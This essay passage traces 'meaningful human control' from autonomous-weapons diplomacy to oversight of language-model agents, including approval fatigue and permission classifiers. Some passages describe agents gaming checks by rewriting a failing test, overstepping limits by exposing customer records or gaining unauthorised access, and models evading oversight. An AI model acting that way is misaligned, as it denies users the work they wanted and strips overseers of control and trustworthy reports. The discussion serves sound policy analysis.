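In 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for the delegates in Geneva. They started from two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses the fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding what is happening. The second case shows that the mere presence of a person is not enough, so Roff and Moyes listed what else control requires:

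- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- Its users have accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the place where they will use it.
- People exercise judgment and act in time, and can still intervene.
- Somebody is accountable, to a definite standard.

The United States preferred a different, slightly older wording. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials explained their preference in a paper for the 2018 talks, pointing out that an operator might control every part of a weapon yet approve each strike by reflex, with hardly any judgment. They also called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of human involvement varies. For example, a ship's missile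 defences have seconds to react, while a drone searching a town may have an hour.

The reflexive operator in the American paper and Roff and Moyes's button-presser are the same example, so the two sides agreed about more than their slogans suggest. They disagreed about who sets the standard. The word "appropriate" lets each armed force judge for itself, but the campaigners wanted a minimum that would bind every state. An officer can also finish exercising judgment at launch, whereas Roff and Moyes asked for a chance to intervene later. The expert group's September 2026 report requires "control and human judgment", which combines the two sides' terms without resolving their disagreement.

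### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, turned the phrase into a general theory. It adapted a 1998 account of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action only if they act from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons, and the mechanism is their own. A driver who would have braked for a child is therefore responsible for driving on when the road is clear, while a driver who takes the same route under hypnosis is not.

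Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to a whole system of people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, set out the two conditions that such a system has to meet:

- **Tracking.** The system is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects.

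They compared tracking to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Likewise, someone who changes jobs only for higher pay is tracking money, however interesting the new work may be. A person who supervises a self-driving car without knowing the traffic rules lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

In the earlier example, soldiers launch a drone towards a stretch of road to destroy tanks. The officer in charge has moral reasons to spare civilians and soldiers who surrender, but the software responds only to what a tank looks like. If a crew stops and waves a white flag from the hatch, the tank looks much the same and the drone still strikes. The drone alone fails the tracking condition, but the condition applies to the whole system, which includes the officer. If the officer sends the drone out for ten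 minutes, over a road where scouts have just seen nothing but advancing tanks, and would have held it back if they had seen a bus, then the system does respond to the presence of a bus, through the officer. Each further hour in the air weakens this link, because the situation on the road can change after the officer has made a decision that can't be changed. That is a good reason for the limits on time and area that the ICRC wants.

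The drone could still fail the tracing condition on that road, because no single person has the understanding that tracing requires. The engineers and the officer have it between them: the engineers know how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a tank, and the officer knows the road, but nobody knows both. The army could fix this by teaching its officers where the software goes wrong.

Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to fix a fault in a company's billing program. The user wants correct bills and also wants customers' details to stay private, but doesn't think to mention privacy. The agent may simply repair the fault. It may instead rewrite a failing test so that the test passes, which means it has tracked the test result but not the user's reason for testing. Or it may copy real customer records to an unprotected folder to use as test data. The user can tell the agent in plain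 words to leave the records alone, and it will usually do so, whereas nobody can explain surrender to the drone. An agent can respond to far more reasons than a drone can, but its users can't be sure beforehand which ones it will respond to.

The agent has more trouble meeting the tracing condition. The user understands billing but not the model, and the developer has tested the model but doesn't know that this billing program exists. The army has the same problem, but the developer can't solve it by training the user, since its own engineers don't fully understand why the model acts as it does. If the condition only requires some engineer to know that agents occasionally tamper with tests, almost any well-tested model passes. But it is doubtful that any model passes if someone must understand why the agent tampered with this particular test.

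Under this theory, a system can satisfy both conditions even if nobody can stop it, as long as it keeps responding to the right reasons and somebody understands it well enough. Many people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" would dislike that consequence. The theory also implies that an off switch does not give meaningful control to a person who does not know when to press it. These conclusions seem right for a ten-minute flight over an empty road, but they are harder to accept for a frontier model, because people want the off switch in case they are wrong about which reasons the model responds to.

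It is also unclear whose reasons count. An agent that writes convincing letters to pensioners on behalf of a fraudster is responding to the fraudster's reasons. The theory excludes this case by requiring that the reasons be moral, but someone has to decide which reasons are moral. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly ask how designers should identify the relevant person in a given situation. In an army, the chain of command gives a rough answer, but a company that sells one model to millions of people in a hundred countries has no comparable structure.

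### From philosophy to engineering

Cavalcante Siebert, van den Hoven and their colleagues wanted to give engineers something more practical. They state that the concept comes from the debates on autonomous weapons, and they list areas where other researchers had since applied it, such as lorries driving in convoy, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

They worked with two imaginary cases. In one, a car can complete whole trips by itself, but its driver must watch the road throughout and take over when it flashes a message and sounds an alarm. In the other, an employer has job candidates record video interviews, and software scores them on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The software has learned what to look for from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. From these cases and the Delft theory, Cavalcante Siebert and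 colleagues derived four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have:

1. **An explicit domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving works, and outside those conditions the driver is responsible. Designers should add moral limits to the technical ones. A hammer can injure a person as well as drive a nail, but only the nail is a proper use.
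2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI should have appropriate pictures of the situation that fit together. The employer in the hiring case hopes for a more diverse staff, while the software pictures a good employee as someone like the present ones.
3. **Responsibility in proportion to control.** People should bear responsibility only as far as they have the ability and the authority to control the system. If the car sounds its alarm a second before a crash, it is unfair to blame the driver.
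4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** Each action of the AI should connect to actions of people who know that they are morally responsible. In the hiring case the software compiles the shortlist automatically, and neither the candidates nor the employer ever learn how it arrived at the scores, so it is hard to find anyone who consciously rejected a candidate.

The researchers arrived at these properties through reasoning and discussion across several disciplines. They did not build systems with and without the properties and compare how often no one was responsible for an outcome, so the list is a reasonable but untested proposal.

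The third property applies best to language-model agents. A contract that makes customers responsible for everything an agent does would violate it unless the customers can foresee the agent's actions and stop them. The first property is the hardest to apply. The maker of a car can list the roads and weather it is designed for, and the maker of a hiring tool can list the jobs it is designed for, but a general-purpose model is valuable because nobody has to list its uses. A business that deploys an agent could still set limits, such as giving it access only to the billing program.

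In 2025, Liu and Xu recommended meaningful human control as a universal principle for governing AI. They describe it as a combination of human understanding of the system, the ability to intervene, and traceable responsibility. They would give AI more freedom where less is at stake. It could do routine work such as data entry alone. In content moderation, it could make proposals under human supervision. In surgery or the deployment of autonomous weapons, it would only support people, who would make the final decision.

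These levels are hard to apply to an agent, which may cross all of them within one task. An agent in a hospital might enter data, suggest a diagnosis and order a drug within a minute. The level for weapons is also ambiguous. If people must make the final decision about each strike, the weapon is no longer autonomous, but if they only have to decide on the launch, the tank-hunting drone meets the requirement. Liu and Xu also expect that accountability will be clear once people can prove that they met their reasonable obligations of control. But the responsibility gap returns if everyone concerned can prove this and the system still does harm, because nobody is then to blame.

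Liu and Xu call meaningful human control more a "control philosophy" than a theory ready for use, and they note that it has no universally accepted definition. In their introduction they credit the concept to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but later they credit it to Article 36. This small slip shows how an AI researcher could use the phrase and cite a source for it without coming across the campaign against killer robots.

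### Statements about controlling frontier AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines warned about meaningful human control in September 2025. A year later Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The following week 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published on 21 September. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and the two governments described the talks differently. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, gives the American account, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

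| Statement | Who is to have control | Over what | Link to the weapons debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call, September 2025 | People in general | Advanced AI | Same phrase and some of the same signatories, but no acknowledgement |
| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | People in general | Microsoft's own models | No acknowledgement |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Companies, governments and perhaps a new international body | Frontier models | No acknowledgement |
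| US account of the Shenzhen talks | An unspecified human being | Military decisions, or only major operations | Same subject, but no mention of the CCW |
| Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks | People in general, with the two governments coordinating | All AI | None |

The Global Call describes meaningful human control as something people are about to lose, not as a standard that a system might meet or fail. Its organisers took the campaign's phrase, or at least used the same one, without its original function as a test for systems.

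The Call for Control that the leaders signed states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but leaves out the word "meaningful". It asks companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

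The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and most were prime ministers or foreign ministers, not heads of state. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Russia, India, Britain and France were not on the original list, although Britain has since proposed a Manchester Compact on keeping humans in control. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's office described the purpose as keeping the most advanced models under the control of humanity. Article 36 had in mind a different sort of control, such as an officer's ability to call off an attack. Humanity can act only through laws and institutions, which is what the leaders were asking for.

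Nothing in the statement connects it with autonomous weapons. To explain their concern, the leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister and one of the two initiators, had compared AI companies with arms companies a few days earlier. He said in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. But his point was about how governments treat dangerous industries, and he could have made it just as well with chemical plants.

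Later documents also point to other precedents. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, lists efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation, including the Call for Control, the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN Security Council meeting on AI. It does not mention the CCW, whose experts had adopted their report two months earlier. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation best placed to connect autonomous weapons with frontier AI, appears only as a respondent. A week after the Call for Control, its policy director replied with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), which demanded that the companies accept immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

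Some signatories had been much more cautious about new rules for weapons. Türkiye's foreign minister signed the Call for Control 17 days after his country's delegation insisted in Geneva that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. Singapore had argued for delay at the weapons talks, and Estonia and Latvia had abstained in a 2024 General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent if the governments think that frontier models and weapons need different rules. But demanding control of models that American and Chinese companies build is also easier than demanding control of weapons that one's own army may want to buy.

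The American account of the Shenzhen talks is much closer to the weapons debate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A soldier who launches the tank-hunting drone towards a road is not beginning a major operation, so the narrow rule would not cover that launch. Even the broad rule requires only that a human be "involved", and Roff and Moyes's button-presser would meet that requirement.

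Xinhua reported no military agreement. It said Xi called on the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it always under human control. He had used similar words at the September summit in Washington, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). At that summit, the governments also agreed on a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that Trump did not want to go much further. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

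The Shenzhen understanding has a closer precedent than the Geneva talks. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to major operations in general. The campaign against killer robots may also have influenced it, since diplomats from both countries had attended twelve years of discussions about human control, but neither government has said so.

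Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The billing agent would therefore have to leave the test alone and report that it could not fix the fault. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is unknown how far its models would comply. Revell summarised the aim of the 37-page document as making sure that humans retain "meaningful control" over the development of superintelligence. The wording is the reporter's, which suggests that the phrase has become ordinary English.

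Microsoft has a personal link to the autonomous weapons debate through Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 and set out the company's idea of a "humanist superintelligence" in 2025. But people who write about superintelligence have been concerned for much longer with machines that accept shutdown, and the draft is easier to explain from that literature.

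### Whether vagueness blocked a treaty

Critics often complain that meaningful human control won wide support because it was vague, and could not become law for the same reason. Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about drones and military AI, made this case in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, April 2026). He called the word "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate. To people who want a total ban, he wrote, it implies a hand on the trigger, while to others it allows control to be spread among everyone who develops and deploys a weapon, so that an engineer who programs the targeting years earlier exercises some of it. He thought that arguing about the word had only left it with less meaning.

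Holland Michel also objected that the standard is too passive. An army can meet it by having a responsible chain of command and a means of stopping the weapon, even if the operator never thinks. He instead proposed "mindful" human control, which requires the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. A weapon's software could enforce some of this by making the user check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive or had trusted the machine uncritically.

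Vagueness helped the phrase to spread. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that it had gained broad support without any consensus about what it required. Liu and Xu see this as an advantage, because the phrase gives supporters and critics of autonomous technology a shared starting point for working out the details. Moyes defended the word "meaningful" in 2016. He argued that any alternative, such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", would still leave states to decide how much control is enough, and that "meaningful" at least implies something human and not merely administrative. His argument also counts against "mindful", because states would have to agree on how attentive an operator must be, and armed forces would have every reason to set a low standard.

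The claim that vagueness prevented a treaty is much weaker. States have often accepted vague standards in the laws of war. The rule of proportionality, which they wrote into a treaty in 1977, forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and nobody has ever defined how much is excessive. The main opponents in Geneva also objected to more than the word "meaningful". Russia wanted no new restrictions, however clearly worded. When the expert group dropped "meaningful" in 2026, it got a report that every delegation could accept, but states still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Holland Michel concedes that multilateral dysfunction is part of the explanation. The vagueness probably slowed the talks somewhat and gave reluctant governments something respectable to argue about, but a more precise word is unlikely to have changed their votes.

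The European Union did write human control into law, in the AI Act of 2024. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. "Effectively" is hardly more precise than "meaningfully", but the legislators listed what overseers must be able to do, such as understanding the system's limits, guarding against over-reliance on it, disregarding its output and stopping it. Much of the list would have been familiar to Roff and Moyes. The legislators could pass the act by majority, and they exempted military systems.

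The Call for Control has a similar structure, with a vague sentence about human control followed by requests for testing, incident reports and verification. A parliament could legislate on any of these requests without deciding what control means. The understanding that Bessent described contains only a vague sentence about human control.

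## Human approval in the loop and language-model agents

The simplest way to keep control of a machine is to keep a human in the loop, which means the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Diplomats in Geneva have debated this arrangement for weapons, the European Union has written parts of it into law, and users of coding agents encounter it whenever they have to approve a command before it runs. It suits a machine that takes one dangerous action at an easily identified moment. But a language-model agent takes many small steps, few of them obviously dangerous, and its users may soon stop reading the approval requests.

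### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons into three types, using terms that specialists already knew. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do both by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input.

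A drone has a human in the loop if its pilot decides when to fire. The Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 according to *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari 2026), detects and engages incoming missiles by itself. A sailor who can switch it off is on the loop. The tank-hunting drone has nobody in the loop after launch, but the soldiers using it would be on the loop if they could follow it by radio and call it off.

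The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive uses different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched weapons with a human on the loop to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and weapons with no human in the loop to its "autonomous weapon system". The match is imperfect because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as having no human in the loop if the operator's oversight was too limited to matter.

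These terms do not specify which of a machine's actions a person must approve. A modern missile steers itself, adjusting its fins thousands of times in a flight, and nobody wants to approve each adjustment. The ICRC answered by singling out two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. In its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it.

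The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) still defines autonomous weapons by these two functions. Under this definition, a missile that navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen, is not autonomous for that reason alone. A simple landmine is autonomous because a footstep sets it off. Software that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition, even if it uses advanced AI.

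In 2016, the ICRC asked when humans should control a weapon. People control it during development, when they decide to activate it, and perhaps while it operates. The ICRC asked whether extensive control during the first two stages could make up for little or none during operation, or whether a person had to judge each attack. In its later paper, it argues that commanders must make sure before activating a weapon that every possible strike would be lawful, so it wants strict limits on the area and duration of the weapon's use.

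In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) granted that the loop terms have an obvious appeal because they give a simplified picture of how people relate to an automated process. But placing ourselves in or on the loop also reassures us, and DiNapoli argued for meaningful human control instead. That reassurance is dangerous because a diagram with a person in it looks the same whether that person has an hour or a second to decide.

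### The loop in European law

In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group advising the Commission applied the same vocabulary to civilian AI. The guidelines define a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. The group dropped the term "human out of the loop" and added "human in command" for someone who oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

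These definitions set a lower standard than those from the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's operator on the loop can override a particular action, while an engineer who reads monthly reports might meet the European definition. The officer who launches the tank-hunting drone could also claim to be "in command" under the European definitions. That standard is reasonable for a film recommendation service, but campaigners in Geneva had spent years rejecting a very similar one for weapons.

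The expert group knew about the weapons debate, because it listed lethal autonomous weapons among its critical concerns, but it did not credit that debate for the loop terms, which engineers had used for decades. In January 2021 the European Parliament addressed military and non-military AI in a single text. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that MEPs wanted AI-enabled systems to let humans "exert meaningful control" and repeated their call for a ban on killer robots. The Commission proposed the AI Act three months later. Influence from the weapons debate is therefore plausible, though nobody seems to have documented it. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, compared the act with European proposals at the weapons talks and found that both prohibit some systems and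 require human oversight of others. She attributed this to shared ethical principles and did not try to show that either set of drafters copied the other.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but does not require a human in the loop for most of them. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The maker may build these measures into the system or leave them to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

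One paragraph comes close to the strict arrangement. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The text, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, allows exceptions where the law considers two checks disproportionate. These exceptions cover law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

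The main weakness of human approval is over-reliance on a system's output, which the act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls "automation bias". *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether requiring that overseers be made aware of this bias will help. The duty falls mainly on the maker, while much of the bias comes from how an employer sets up the job, and a court would struggle to decide whether someone had been aware enough. Kowalczewska reports a similar complaint that makers have too much freedom to decide what triggers oversight. She adds that the military proposals put more of the duty on users, especially commanders. That seems the better choice for this problem, because an employer who gives a clerk 600 cases a day has done more to cause automation bias than the software's maker has.

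The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, noted in December 2025 that European standards bodies were still developing the technical standard on logging, transparency and oversight. Article 14 applies only to uses on the act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list would probably not cover an agent that repairs a billing program.

### Scales of agent autonomy

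Long before language-model agents existed, engineers ranked machines by how much of the decision-making they left to people. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on undersea robots at MIT, described ten levels. At the bottom, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the person. Human Rights Watch's three types are a shorter version of the same idea.

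*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much of the program's behaviour the model decides. The last column of the table applies the paper's levels to the billing program.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Rewording a payment reminder |
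| Router | Which of two prepared paths to follow | How each path works | Sending a complaint to refunds or to technical support |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions the program performs | Looking up a customer's balance |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Which functions exist | Running prepared tests until it finds the fault |
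| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | Writing a new payment routine and running it |

Mitchell and colleagues then examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust, change as people give up control. They drew on published research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports rather than experiments. Some benefits grew with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help, but so did the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels, a developer controls the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may cause a security breach that no developer foresaw. The researchers found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and concluded that companies should build only semi-autonomous agents.

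That conclusion was already hard to defend when they published it, and by late 2026 ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code. Mitchell and colleagues have a partial answer, because they defined full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that can touch only one folder, and must ask before it connects to the internet, is still within such constraints. But then the top level combines what an agent can do with what people let it do, and the same model may write code under close supervision in one case and unattended in another.

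*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, separates an agent's autonomy, which its designer chooses, from its ability. The paper ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver is roughly the human in the loop, and the observer, who watches and can press an emergency stop, is the human on the loop. This scale is more useful for rules than one based on ability, because a regulator or an employer can require a role but can hardly forbid an ability that most good models have.

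Mitchell and colleagues' paper and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) both borrowed examples and moral arguments from the weapons debate, but their scales came from engineering. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their levels from other people's work on software agents, not from any classification of weapons. They used autonomous weapons as a warning, describing them as able to engage targets "without meaningful human control", and cited a 2020 engineering report co-written by Heather Roff, who also co-wrote the 2016 briefing paper on that phrase. But their closing example is a false alarm in which American computers wrongly reported a mass launch of Soviet missiles and people caught the error by checking other warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* cites work on killer robots and human dignity, a moral defence of autonomous weapons, and an early text on building friendly superintelligence.

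### One decisive act and many small ones

The idea of critical functions works because a weapon has a decisive act. The harm begins when the weapon uses force, and everyone in the negotiation can identify that moment. A rule can then require a person's approval at that point and leave the rest, such as flying and searching, to the machine.

An agent's work has no such moment. Asked to fix the billing program, it might read some customer records to reproduce the fault, copy ten of them into a test file, save it with the project, and later upload the project to a site that outside contractors can see. A reasonable person might approve each step, but together the steps expose ten customers' private details, and whoever approves the upload sees only a request to upload the project. Mitchell and colleagues warned that "seemingly safe individual operations could combine in harmful ways". Approving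 actions one at a time does not protect against harm from the sequence unless the approver remembers the earlier steps and understands how they fit together.

An agent's uses are open-ended, so nobody can list its critical functions as the ICRC did for weapons. An agent may delete files, spend money, send messages, change passwords or publish a web page, and whether any of these is critical depends on the circumstances. A command that harmlessly deletes a temporary file may look almost identical to one that deletes the only copy of last year's accounts.

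*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) lists some newer positions that describe agents better than the original three. A human over the loop gives the system a task, or comments on the result afterwards so that it does better next time. A human along the loop is alerted only when the system meets an unusual case or an error. Most people who use agents are in one of these positions much of the time. Küsters and Conradie use the example of a self-driving car to show the weakness of being along the loop. The system may recognise a problem too late for the person to act.

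Users end up there because reviewing every action takes so long. Suppose the billing agent takes 600 actions during a job, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each one before approving it. The reviewing takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which may be longer than the reviewer would have needed to fix the fault without an agent. Now suppose that 12 of the actions are irreversible, such as paying a refund or emailing a customer, and that the agent asks for approval only for those. At the same speed, the reviewing takes 4 minutes. Even if the reviewer spent five minutes on each request, it would take only an hour.

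Twelve is not unrealistically low. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API. It estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, which would be about 5 in 600.

This saves work only if the actions are sorted correctly. If the sorting puts a refund among the 588 harmless actions, nobody looks at it. If it flags too much, the reviewer is soon back to reading hundreds of requests. A fixed list of dangerous commands is predictable but misses any that nobody anticipated. Letting the agent decide when to ask requires trusting the system that the reviewer is there to check. A separate model can also do the sorting. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reported that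 the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If it missed irreversible actions at the same rate, about two of the 12 would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

Even perfect sorting would not have caught the leak of customer records, since most of the steps that led to it were reversible. A better remedy is to limit what the agent can reach. An agent with no access to real customer records cannot leak them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections had cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. The ICRC similarly observed in 2016 that existing missile defences stayed under control mostly because they had one task, a narrow class of targets, a small area of operation and an operator who could switch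 them off. This part of the weapons debate fits agents better than the idea of a human in the loop does, although an agent that cannot reach the customer records may also be unable to find the fault.

### How carefully people approve

Psychologists studied automation bias for decades before the AI Act mentioned it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they had learned that the gauges were always correct.

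Students in a simulator have little at stake, so experiments with professionals are more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was correct and in about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

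Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. This is a problem for any rule that depends on brief training, because such training might make sceptics overconfident. However, the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and trained officers may behave differently.

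Reports from Gaza suggest that human approval of strikes can be cursory. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied this account, saying that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the military can check the timings. There is little dispute, however, that a person had to approve each strike, which means there was a human in the loop.

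Küsters and Conradie argue that Israel and the United States both nominally keep a human in the loop, but that this safeguard fails because of the conditions operators work under. An officer whose superiors count the targets and seldom punish mistakes has a strong incentive to approve quickly. Language models make the problem worse by presenting wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. They recommend training against automation bias, software that shows operators the reasons for a recommendation, and a minimum delay before anyone can act on it. These proposals are sensible, but some of the evidence is weaker than the argument. Küsters and Conradie call it increasingly certain that Claude, working inside an American targeting system, identified an Iranian school that a strike destroyed in 2026, but they rely on a personal newsletter and a newspaper article whose headline says that AI "got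 the blame".

SIPRI (2025) describes the wider pattern, using a European research project on how armed forces design AI systems, train people for them and use them. The project found that these practices can reduce people's role in decisions to use force, and that broad principles do little to prevent this. The talks in Geneva are poorly suited to addressing the problem because the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes decision-support systems such as Lavender, which recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. The proposed treaty would therefore not cover some of the systems in the most troubling reports about human approval.

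When Anthropic introduced its classifier in March 2026, it reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had been approving 93 percent of permission requests. At that rate, a user would refuse 42 requests in a job with 600. Anthropic gave users' fatigue as a reason for the change.

The 93 percent approval rate shows that people rarely refuse an agent's requests, which is consistent with inattention but does not prove it. If most of the requests are sensible, a careful reviewer might also approve 93 percent of them. The radiologist experiment is informative because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. A similar test for coding agents would require inserting harmful requests into ordinary work and counting how many people approve them.

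In Anthropic's February study, newer users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic saw this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms of the weapons debate, they move from in the loop to on the loop. That may well be a better use of their attention, but they have to be watching to notice a mistake, and an agent may work for an hour while its user is away. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* described supervision on the loop as the ability to intervene and deactivate, which a user who isn't watching can't do in practice.

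### Two meanings of control

Every problem described so far comes from people delegating too much, approving too quickly or ceasing to watch. This was also the main fear in the weapons debate. The tank-hunting drone might hit a bus because its software is crude, or because an officer sent it somewhere it should not have gone, but nobody imagines that the drone wants to hit the bus and is hiding this. Human control in this sense means that people keep certain decisions for themselves, and it fails when they give those decisions away.

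Frontier AI policy has adopted that worry and added another, that a model may deceive its users or go beyond the task they gave it. Control in this second sense means that people can keep a system within limits even if it behaves as though it were trying to escape them. An army could achieve the first kind of control by ordering its officers to make every decision to fire, but a company could not achieve the second kind with a similar order.

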